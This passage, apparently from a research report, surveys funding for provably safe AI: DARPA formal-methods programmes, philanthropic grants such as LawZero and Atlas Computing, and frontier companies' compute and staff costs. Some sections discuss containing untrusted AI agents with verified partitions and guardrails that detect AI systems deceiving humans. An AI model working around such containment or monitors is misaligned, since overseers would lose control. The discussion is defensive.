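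HACMS had no funding for 2018, but DARPA requested $17m that year for a successor, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). HACMS had mostly secured vehicles that already existed. Under CASE, engineers would work out what a system needed to resist cyberattacks before building it, and then use design tools and provers to meet those requirements.

Some of the same people also stayed in the field. Daigle (2017), in *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks*, reported that DARPA had chosen a HACMS team for further work on protecting its platforms. The team consisted of the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the engineering laboratory HRL, the University of Minnesota and the Australian research network Data61. Keeping such a group together is easier than forming a new one, because its members have already learned to combine formal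 methods with practical engineering.

By April 2025, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* listed ten programmes under the heading of formal methods. The list includes methods for making small repairs to old software and for tracking the components inside a program, neither of which necessarily involves a proof. The same page lists 13 open-source tools, one of which is a collection of eight million PDF files for testing. All 13 are for data formats and the parsers that read them. Parsers matter because attackers often get into a system by sending it malformed data.

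One of the ten is PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), which is developing tools that let engineers use proofs without becoming specialists. It is the DARPA programme closest to ARIA's current aim of making verified software affordable. BAE Systems, a defence company, received a $6m contract under PROVERS. Other teams may have received much more or much less, so this contract does not indicate the size of the whole programme.

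DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes two further efforts to get existing tools into use. In the Capstone programme, DARPA and the armed services jointly fund projects of about 24 months on military platforms already in operation. DARPA also hopes that formal methods will speed up the official approval software needs before military use. The Accelerator would provide seed money for smaller, 18-month projects in which makers of formal-methods tools work with defence contractors. Because the services pay part of the cost of Capstone, its projects will cost more in total than DARPA spends on them.

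Three other programmes are harder to classify. TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) would automatically convert old C software into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit. Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) is meant to develop AI that helps mathematicians find and prove new results. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning to make AI systems more trustworthy. DARPA lists TRACTOR among its formal-methods programmes, but not the other two.

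| Programme | Main aim | Best-fitting circle |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS and CASE | Protect military systems against cyberattack | Wide |
| Capstone and Accelerator | Bring existing tools into military use | Wide |
| PROVERS | Let ordinary engineers use proofs | Wide, or middle where AI writes the proofs |
| TRACTOR | Convert C programs into Rust | Middle, if the translations come with proofs |
| expMath | Speed up mathematics with AI | Middle |
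| ANSR | Make AI systems more trustworthy | Edge of the narrow circle |

TRACTOR does not clearly belong in the narrow circle, although Dalrymple and colleagues use translation between programming languages as their first example of guaranteed-safe AI. It aims to remove old security flaws, and a program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing. A guarantee would require a proof that the new program behaves like the old one, except where the old one was unsafe.

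ANSR is closer to guaranteed-safe AI research because it concerns the behaviour of AI systems themselves. It is still a borderline case, since combining a neural network with logical rules does not by itself produce a guarantee.

### What carries over to AI

The HACMS researchers could usually write down what their software was supposed to do. For example, flight-control code should keep an aircraft stable, and camera software should not be able to send commands to the engine. It is much harder to specify what a general-purpose AI system should do when it advises a patient or manages a company's accounts. The proofs for Little Bird would not help with this, because an AI pilot could choose a dangerous route even if no outsider had hacked its computer and every partition worked as designed.

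The camera test is still relevant because an untrusted AI agent is in some ways like a hacker who already has access to one part of a computer. Verified partitions could stop the agent from reaching other programs or changing its own permissions. Some of ARIA's cybersecurity awards fund work on containing AI agents. DARPA's test strengthens the case for these awards because it showed that a similar boundary can hold against people trying to cross it.

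The comparison is limited because the camera performed a minor function, so engineers could isolate it almost completely. An AI agent is useful only if it can affect something outside its partition, such as by writing code, sending messages or operating equipment. It could cause harm through those permitted channels without breaching the partition. Developers would still need to specify which messages or actions are acceptable, which is the part of guaranteed-safe AI that HACMS largely avoided.

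Tools carry over more easily. A team could isolate an AI agent with the seL4 kernel, which DARPA includes among its examples of formal methods. It could also use verified parsers to check the data that passes between the agent and the rest of the system. Both tools work whether the isolated software is a camera program or a language model. A guaranteed-safe AI team can therefore benefit from years of military spending that does not appear in its own budget.

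The most valuable contribution of DARPA's programmes to guaranteed-safe AI may be experienced people. Fisher, who ran HACMS and later directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, has seen formal methods go from research teams to a military helicopter. Few other heads of research agencies have probably done so. But DARPA's programmes also compete with guaranteed-safe AI for specialists. A proof engineer who spends two years on a Capstone project can't work for ARIA during that time, even if the experience makes them more useful afterwards.

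The narrow total therefore excludes DARPA's money, even though DARPA paid for some of the tools and experience that guaranteed-safe AI relies on.

### The Pentagon's case for formal methods

In April 2025 DARPA called formal methods a proven solution to the military's software vulnerabilities. It said they could drastically improve the security of both old and new systems, and that rapid adoption would significantly reduce the risk. HACMS is evidence that formal methods can secure particular vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that they would work across all the military's software, much of which is old and was never designed for verification.

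The resources needed to adopt formal methods are less certain than the benefits. DARPA says the Capstone projects will assess how much money, time and expertise the military services need to adopt different methods, and how much resilience they gain. The results will go into a best-practice guide. The decision to collect these figures suggests that DARPA does not yet have reliable ones for typical military systems.

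The technology's slow spread also suggests that cost or expertise remains an obstacle. Eight years after the last HACMS funding, DARPA was still calling for broad adoption. It has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and says that many of its tools have moved to the armed services for further development and use. Slow procurement could also explain the slow spread, as could contracts that give suppliers little reason to prevent vulnerabilities. But if verification were cheap and easy to add to existing software, contractors would probably need less encouragement to use it.

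The Accelerator is designed to provide better evidence. A red team would attack each system, developers would apply their tools, and a second assessment would measure the effect and the work involved. Anyone with access to the results could calculate how much work each improvement took. Outsiders may see only some of the results, since the military has good reasons not to publish the weaknesses of systems it still uses.

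Even complete results would not compare formal methods with conventional security work. Any system should become safer after experts spend 18 months improving it, with or without proofs. The military would learn more if DARPA gave some teams the same time and money to improve similar systems by conventional means, and had the same red team attack both sets of systems. Otherwise the services may learn from the guide what formal methods cost, but not whether they could have bought the same security for less.

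## Philanthropic grants for provable safety

Private donors gave about $550m to AI safety in 2025. Between about $1m and $30m of that plausibly went to provable safety, which here means work towards proofs or quantitative guarantees about AI systems or the software they write. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from a single organisation, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero.

### The main donors

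The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates how much each of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
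| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |

A few smaller funds bring the totals to about $550m and $1.8bn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

The figures in the 2026 column are rough. Longview's doubles the growth of the first six months, and one of the others is already out of date. The *Survival & Flourishing Fund* page puts the fund's main 2026 round at $63.6m, although the fund had expected to distribute between $14m and $28m. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the only funder of its 2025 round, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026.

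Wealth from a frontier company also began to fund a good deal of safety work in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had made no AI-safety grants before then. The *Bulletin* estimates that a quarter of the $1bn the foundation plans to give this year will go to AI safety. Gifts from employees of frontier companies are harder to trace because the *Bulletin* sorts money by fund. If a researcher gives through an adviser such as Longview, the gift appears only as part of Longview's total.

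### LawZero's money

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it had 15 staff and $30m, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That is $20m a year, nearly as much as ARIA's whole Safeguarded AI programme, and $1.3m per employee. Salaries could account for only a small part of this, so the budget must have allowed for heavy computing, rapid hiring or both.

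A grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 brought LawZero's philanthropic funding to more than $35m. Other donors include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Some of the support probably began before LawZero's launch. In 2024 Tallinn gave $4m to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that incubated LawZero, for a project called Safe AI for Humanity.

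Governments have since promised several times as much as the donors gave. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300m (about US$210m to US$225m, at US$0.70 to US$0.75 per Canadian dollar). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150m from Canada and €100m from Germany. The German share was worth more than C$160m, so the two shares total slightly more than the announced maximum.

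At its maximum, this funding is nearly three times ARIA's commitment to Safeguarded AI. It came shortly before the launch money was due to run out, around the end of 2026. LawZero's announcement does not give a period for the funding. Over five years it would average $42m to $45m a year, about twice the launch budget, and over three years $70m to $75m a year.

LawZero plans to use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C. The announcement gives no new headcount. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero needs the infrastructure to do its research at scale, and LawZero has said elsewhere that it spends the vast majority of its money on compute. It had already received compute from the chipmaker NVIDIA in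 July (LawZero, 2026). It did not publish the value of that gift, so cash totals understate its resources.

In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio described a plan in which LawZero would first demonstrate its method on open-source models. It would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. He considered that scale necessary because a system that guards an AI agent has to be at least as smart as the agent.

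This requirement ties LawZero's costs to those of frontier companies, because each time they train a more capable agent, LawZero needs a more capable guard. By contrast, a proof checker of a few hundred lines can stay the same size even as the AI writing the proofs becomes more capable. C$300m is a very large sum for safety research, but it may not be large for an organisation that has to keep up with frontier companies.

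### Does LawZero offer a guarantee?

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which predicts what is true or what will happen but has no goals of its own. It could be used as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action is harmful and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The core of the system is a Predictor, and Bengio and his co-authors present a formal argument that it is safe. They train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The data consist of statements labelled with their context, so the Predictor can distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". They argue that such a Predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent that chooses its answers to achieve some outcome.

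Scientist AI has rough counterparts to all three parts of a guaranteed-safe system. The Predictor's knowledge serves as the world model, a description of harm serves as the specification, and the estimated probability replaces the verifier. If training approaches the posterior, Scientist AI could meet the weakest version of Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which accepts an estimate that converges on the right probability.

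The difficulty is that a network trained for a limited time only approximates the posterior. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with an estimated chance of harm up to 1 in 10,000, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each right at that limit. If the estimates are correct and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action that day is about 10%. If the true risks are ten times the estimates, it is 63%. An argument about the ideal Predictor does not rule out a tenfold error in the real one. A user would need a bound on the error and a way to check that bound without trusting the Predictor.

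LawZero's aim therefore places it in the narrow category of guaranteed-safe AI research, although it has not yet shown that it can deliver such a guarantee. This classification seems fair because Bengio is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Others could reasonably exclude LawZero, and it is much larger than every other recipient, so any total should be given both with and without it.

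### What Atlas Computing did with $1.9m

Atlas Computing is closer in size to a typical provable-safety non-profit. Evan Miyazono founded it in October 2023 to build prototypes and a community around ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. At the time of *Announcing Atlas Computing*, it had raised nearly $1m and had two staff, Miyazono and Daniel Windham, and no office. The main donors were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs, a technology company where Miyazono had led research.

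Atlas Computing, which had two people when it made its early plans, aimed to hold a 200-person conference on provably safe AI, persuade at least one government official to help train more researchers, and convince the US standards agency NIST that the approach belonged among its options. It was also looking for someone to run a competition in predicting whether chemicals are toxic.

Atlas publishes its accounts, which few recipients do. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page showed $2.07m raised and $1.90m paid out as of April 2026. Most of the money came in after April 2024, so Atlas spent a little under $1m a year. The $167,000 balance would last about two months at that rate, or just under five at the lower annual budget estimated on the page.

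Some of the money paid for tools. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* page describes a grant for an AI tool that would generate, review and validate specifications for code, and the accounts show $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, said the team would start with plain-language descriptions of cryptography. Specifications are a sensible area for a small team because they still depend on people. Atlas has also organised meetings that bring together researchers in formal methods and AI.

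A budget of about $2m over two years produced prototypes, meetings and some influence on other people's plans, but not a verified system on the scale of seL4, which cost roughly $3m.

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2.78m for Atlas in its main round, more than the accounts show for Atlas's whole history up to April. By then Atlas had a new strategy. Miyazono (2026) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* that it would help create new organisations to deal with neglected obstacles to an "AI Resilient future", including the security of model weights, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Some of the new grant, which the fund describes only as general support, will therefore probably pay for work that doesn't involve proofs.

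Even if all of it went to verification, $2.78m is less than ARIA's average cybersecurity award, which is worth about $3.4m to $3.7m.

A few hundred thousand dollars can fund a smaller verification project. *High Voltage*, by Galois, the software company that worked on HACMS, describes a project with the research organisation RAND to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code. The code is the part of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, that lets two computers agree on their keys. At seL4's estimated cost per line, verifying it would cost $420,000. Galois wants to use AI to do the work faster than manual verification could. If it fails, it plans to document exactly where the tools fell short, which could be nearly as useful to the next donor as a proof. Galois refers readers to RAND for the funders' names, so it is unclear whether the money is philanthropic.

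### Money for mathematics and for ordinary software

Donors also fund proof-writing AI because they care about mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs funds for donors, manages the AI for Math Fund. The trading firm XTX Markets is the fund's founding donor. UCLA Computer Science reports that the first round attracted 280 applications and that the fund raised its budget from $9m to $18m. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page lists 29 grants, which average about $620,000. Under the terms in *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, each grant could be worth up to $1m and last up to 24 months. XTX Markets has since added $13m for a second round, which took applications until the end of March 2026.

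These grants fit the middle circle at best. In one, described by MIT News, two mathematicians are connecting a large database of mathematical objects to the library of the proof assistant Lean. In another, Raghu Meka at UCLA and Pravesh Kothari at Princeton are developing search algorithms that find proofs automatically. Neither project is about AI safety, although both may produce tools that make safety proofs easier to produce. Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, named the synthesis of verifiable code as one of the fund's possible benefits, alongside better mathematics and better reasoning in AI systems. Frontier companies also want better reasoning, so some of this money will help frontier development as well as guaranteed-safe AI research.

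Foundations outside AI safety can give even more. Aarhus University's *Lars Birkedal receives Villum Investigator Grant* reports that the Danish Villum Foundation gave DKK 30m to one professor's centre on program verification. That is more than $4m, and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for clearly identifiable verification work in its 2026 round. The centre belongs in the wide circle because it studies ordinary software. A search of AI-safety funders would miss both the centre and the specialists it trains.

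### Which grants count

Searching a grant database for words like "proof" or "verification" is an unreliable way to find grants for provable safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once supported "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs", a project to prove that the alignment problem cannot be solved. In 2026 it also gave TamperSec $598,000 for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection". "Verification" there probably means checking how people use AI chips, not proving that a program meets a specification.

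A better rule is to count a grant if its stated purpose, or the recipient's main work, is to produce proofs or quantitative guarantees about AI systems or the code they write. General support for such organisations then counts in full, which overstates the total when they also do other work. The table applies this rule to the fund's 2026 round.

| Recipient | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
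| James Payor, research on the foundations of formal verification | $207,000 | Yes |
| Stanford University, Lean Verification for Safe AI | Up to $75,000 | Yes |
| Atlas Computing | $2.78m | Probably, though only part may go to verification |
| Topos Institute and an applied category theory conference | Up to $673,000 | Borderline; supporting mathematics |
| Oath Technologies | $2.98m | Unclear; listed only as general support |

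The first two rows make up 0.4% of the $63.6m round. Adding Atlas raises the share to 4.8%, the category theory grants bring it to 5.9%, and Oath Technologies would take it to 10.5%. The share going to provable safety therefore depends mostly on whether the Atlas and Oath Technologies grants are counted, and on what those two recipients do next.

Topos is a borderline case because it mostly develops mathematics that other people might use to build world models. The fund has supported it steadily, with about $3m in ten grants since the second half of 2021, and has been more patient than most philanthropic funders in this area. Funding from ARIA and DARPA also connects it to the government programmes.

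### Counting regranted money once

Topos Institute's funding also shows how the same money can be counted twice. On its *Supporters* page, Topos thanks both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Atlas Computing, which the fund also supports. If the fund gave Atlas $1m and Atlas passed $100,000 of it to Topos, adding the fund's grants to the income of both recipients would give a total of $2.1m, although the fund gave only $1m.

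Intermediaries can also hide the original donor. The largest contributor in Atlas's accounts, at $805,000, is a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Bank, which lets a donor direct gifts without being named. This is very likely the $800,000 that Atlas had earlier reported was on its way from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes makes grants through other institutions' accounts. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* page records a $100,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, but neither organization appears among Atlas's main contributors. The money either arrived through an intermediary or went to a different account.

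Totals for the whole field can also count the same money twice. Moskovitz finances Coefficient Giving and now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *Bulletin* warns of some repetition between its rows but says this is unlikely to change the overall picture. The safest method is to count each dollar only when it leaves the original donor.

### An estimate of the share

For the field as a whole, the estimates below compare annual rates with the $550m that donors gave in 2025. They use Atlas's average spending rate, the rate LawZero planned at its launch, and half of the AI for Math Fund's $18m first round, since its grants can last two years. They exclude LawZero's government money.

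| What counts as provable safety | Amount per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing and James Payor | $1.2m | 0.2% |
| The same plus Topos | $1.4m | 0.25% |
| The same plus LawZero | $21m | 3.9% |
| The same plus the AI for Math Fund | $30m | 5.4% |

The last line adds the AI for Math Fund's $9m a year to the total as well, because the *Bulletin* does not include that fund. The *Bulletin* also omits two of LawZero's donors, the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which makes the third line slightly too high.

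The low estimates are more likely to be wrong, and are probably too low, because they cover only recipients whose work is easy to identify. Coefficient Giving alone made 226 AI-safety grants in 2025. If 1% of its $400m went to similar projects, the first line would rise from $1.2m (0.2%) to more than $5m (nearly 1%). A share between 1% and 5% seems the best guess, with LawZero accounting for most of it.

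Provable safety's share of AI safety philanthropy may well have fallen in 2026, despite the larger grants. Atlas, Payor, Stanford, Topos and the category theory conference received a total of about $3.7m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together with LawZero's $20m a year, that would be 1.3% of the expected $1.8bn. Philanthropy for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year, and the easily identifiable provable-safety grants have not kept up.

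### Why donors give little, and why some give more

Funders rarely explain why they did not support something, so their reasons have to be inferred from their priorities and the grants they did make. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas its $100,000 to explore technical topics and develop concrete proposals for possible later funding, and categorised the grant as building capacity in the field. Open Philanthropy seems to have found the idea interesting but not yet seen a project worth a few million dollars, which was reasonable given that Atlas had started with two people.

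Funders' priorities also differ. The *Bulletin* describes Macroscopic as focused on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced systems, none of which obviously requires a proof. The OpenAI Foundation concentrates on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and young people. Verified software could fit under cybersecurity, but it would have to compete with quicker ways of finding and fixing flaws. Tallinn, who provided about three-quarters of Atlas's 2026 grant, explicitly includes safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware among his priorities.

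Another obstacle is that few organisations may be ready to receive a large grant. In a paper advocating formal verification, Atlas Computing lists funding, talent and jobs as bottlenecks. These reinforce each other, because specialists will not move into a field without jobs and donors hesitate to fund a field without specialists. Advocates can fairly argue that this is a reason to give more, since somebody has to go first, but the argument is weaker for very large sums, because a group that has never spent more than about $1m a year cannot sensibly spend $20m the next.

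A donor could also follow Dalrymple's argument for cancelling ARIA's machine-learning organisation and wait for frontier companies to build better proof-writing AI. Waiting makes less sense for work on specifications, which Schmidt Sciences paid Atlas to do. That grant was only $300,000, so the funder would have lost little if better models had made the tool unnecessary.

Some of the largest sums have come from funders who also had other aims. XTX Markets pays for proofs because it wants to advance mathematics. The ministers who announced LawZero's C$300m talked about safety, but also about jobs, competitiveness and reducing dependence on other countries' AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned the "mathematically grounded approach" as one attraction among several. Organisations that want more money for provable safety may do better by offering funders verified software,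 new mathematics or domestic AI than by asking them to pay for guarantees alone. But the funder's other aim could take over. A government that wants a national AI champion, for example, might accept a capable model without the guarantees.

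## What frontier companies spend on compute and staff

Anthropic spent about $21.8bn on compute in the year to September 2026, and OpenAI spent roughly $17bn in 2025. Each company used about two-thirds of its compute for research and most of the rest to serve customers. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they don't report the cost separately from their other spending, so outsiders can only guess at it.

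The new Anthropic figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, and from two amendments in November. The quarterly accounts for 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so its figures come from a leak. In June, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reported on audited accounts that he had seen and the Financial Times had verified.

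Anthropic has now reported operating expenses of $12.65bn for 2025 in its filed accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, had used press reports to estimate the company's total expenses for that year at $9.7bn. Some of the difference may arise because the press figure was based on a projected loss that excluded depreciation and certain other costs.

### Anthropic's costs

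Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, when it was $433m. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33bn for 2025. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8bn in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.4bn in the same months of 2025. Adding the last quarter of 2025 gives $21.8bn for the twelve months to September 2026.

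Even that total is out of date. Anthropic spent $9.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40bn a year. But some of the increase comes from higher compute prices rather than greater use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5bn of the quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than multi-year ones.

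The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's compute between research and customers. The figures for research and free access are partly Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
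| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| All compute | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

Research and internal use rose from about half of the total to two-thirds. The split is approximate because Anthropic runs its machines as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides each workload's share. "Internal use" also includes Claude doing the company's own work, which may not be research.

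Applying the same proportions to the year to September 2026 gives a rough figure of $14.5bn, two-thirds of $21.8bn. However, Anthropic buys short-term compute when customer demand exceeds its capacity, so much of the expensive $5bn may have gone to serving customers. If all of it did, two-thirds of the remaining $16.8bn is about $11bn. Anthropic therefore probably spent between $11bn and $14.5bn on research compute that year.

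Staff cost much less than compute. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's personnel costs at $1.71bn in the third quarter. About $1.1bn of this was stock pay, which leaves $0.6bn for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, Anthropic spends about $4.4bn a year on stock pay and $2.4bn on the rest. These figures cover all employees, including sales and office staff.

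In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs were about $34.5bn (revenue plus operating loss). Compute made up 55% of this and staff 14%. Most of the rest is probably marketing and the share of sales that goes to cloud companies and other partners, plus $2bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches charitable donations. Compute costs rose by more than three-quarters between the second and third quarters, while staff costs fell slightly.

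Compute makes up 55% of Anthropic's spending, while even ARIA's cybersecurity teams may spend only 40% of a typical grant on it. However, Anthropic also has to pay for selling a product to thousands of businesses.

### OpenAI's costs

OpenAI's costs and expenses were $34bn in 2025, against revenue of $13.1bn. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* lists $19.2bn for research and development, $7.5bn for cost of revenue (mainly the cost of serving customers) and $5.7bn for sales and marketing. Research and development cost $7.8bn in 2024.

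None of these lines is purely compute, but payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, are a useful guide. Microsoft received $10.6bn of the research spending. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it also received about 81% of the cost of revenue, or another $6.1bn. If these payments were all for computing, research accounted for about 64% of the computing OpenAI bought from Microsoft.

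This estimate leaves out other suppliers, but OpenAI probably paid them little in 2025. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* puts OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft at roughly $17.2bn, which is close to the whole compute budget of about $17bn that Epoch AI's figures imply.

That leaves $8.6bn of research and development spending that did not go to Microsoft. Much of it is probably researchers' pay, in cash and shares, but some could be for data, equipment and computing from other companies. The figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on researchers' pay than as an estimate.

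| Yearly cost | Anthropic, 2026 rate | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $11.9bn | About $10.6bn |
| Inference compute | $6.0bn | About $6.1bn |
| Cash pay and benefits | $2.4bn | Unknown |
| Stock pay | $4.4bn | Unknown |

Anthropic's compute figures are its spending for the first half of 2026 multiplied by two, and its pay figures are those for the third quarter multiplied by four. The two columns look similar mainly because they are from different years. In 2025, Anthropic spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI.

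According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If 64% still goes to research, that would be about $32bn of research compute, but the share could easily change as OpenAI gains customers.

### Which figure to compare with a grant

Research compute is the closest match to a research grant, since inference is a production cost. A grant also pays people, so the comparison should include what the company pays its researchers.

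Most of the figures in the news about Anthropic are much larger.

| Figure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at the top of the offer price | November 2026 | $1,020bn |
| Purchase commitments and leases | To 2045 | $900.9bn |
| Net loss | Nine months of 2026 | $104bn |
| Revenue | Nine months of 2026 | $33.2bn |
| All compute | Nine months of 2026 | $18.8bn |
| Research compute | First half of 2026 | $5.9bn |

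Revenue can be a misleading substitute for research spending, because it depends on customers and can move quite differently. It is still the most tempting one, since companies report it often and it is roughly the right size. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16bn in the first half of 2025, slightly less than it spent on research compute. A year later it was $16.3bn, nearly three times as much as research compute. The ratio of revenue to a fixed grant would therefore have grown 14-fold, while research compute grew only fivefold.

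Valuation is an even worse measure of yearly costs, because it reflects what investors think the company will earn in future. Reports had suggested Anthropic might be worth $2tn, but the price range announced on 10 November implied about $1.02tn at most, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic's expected value had almost halved, although it had not cut any research.

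Anthropic's net loss of $104bn is misleading because most of it reflects investors valuing the company more highly. Anthropic raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes gain value when the company does, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. These and similar charges made up about $94bn of the total. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 is no more helpful, since Republic World puts it at $38.5bn and Cape Fear Advisors at $60.4bn, although both give the same operating loss of $20.9bn.

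### Pledges and plans

Multi-year pledges can more reasonably be counted as costs, because the companies may have to pay them. Anthropic's total of $900.9bn covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It rose by $5.5bn in the eight days after the previous amendment. Only $70.7bn of the total falls due in the year to September 2027, and this includes computing for customers as well as research.

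Some contracts are also easier to leave than others. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110bn by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5bn, but Anthropic can cancel it from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). If it cancelled early, it would pay only a fraction of the $120.5bn.

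Dividing a compute pledge by its number of years is a less reliable guide to spending in a given year than it would be for a grant, because payments start low and rise as new data centres open. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103bn a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, but only $70.7bn is due under all of the company's contracts in the coming year.

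OpenAI's plans are similar in size but less certain. It expects to spend about $750bn on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665bn, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

If the $750bn covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and begins with this year's $50bn, spending would have to grow by about 57% a year and reach roughly $300bn in 2030. That growth is slower than OpenAI's recent tripling, so the plan is not absurd. But it depends on the company finding the money, electricity and customers, and the forecast, which has already changed by $85bn, could change again. Comparisons should not count the $750bn as money OpenAI has already spent.

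### Experiments and final training runs

Press reports about the cost of AI often give the price of training a particular model. This price usually covers the final training run, the long computation that produces the model the company releases. Before that, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs, data and settings, and they sometimes abandon a large model.

These earlier stages cost more than the final runs. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI spent about $5bn on research compute and $2bn on inference in 2024. Most of the $5bn probably went on experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 article whose title gives the same conclusion, that final training runs account for a minority of research compute spending. For OpenAI in 2024, that would be less than $2.5bn, possibly much less.

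As an invented example, suppose the final training run for a released model costs $100m. To prepare for it, researchers train 50 small models at $2m each, for another $100m. They also abandon two other full-sized runs halfway through, at $50m each. The company has then spent $300m on research compute, a third of it on the final run.

Training runs can last for weeks or months, and having to abandon one is a normal risk for frontier companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

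If a theory team funded by ARIA tries three mathematical approaches and two fail, the grant pays for all three. Counting only a company's successful run would therefore be unfair, so the comparison should include all its research compute. The match is still imperfect because some of a company's experiments aim to make its models cheaper to serve, which few safety funders would support.

### What Google and Meta spend

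Very little of the capital expenditure that Google and Meta report can be traced to developing AI models. Together with Amazon and Microsoft, they planned to spend about $725bn in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after first-quarter earnings. In November, Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish report citing Reuters, put the total at more than 7,300bn kronor, or at least $720bn at about 10 kronor to the dollar. Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounts for about $200bn of the total and Meta for about $140bn.

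Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that these four companies and Oracle spent $230bn in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1tn in 2027.

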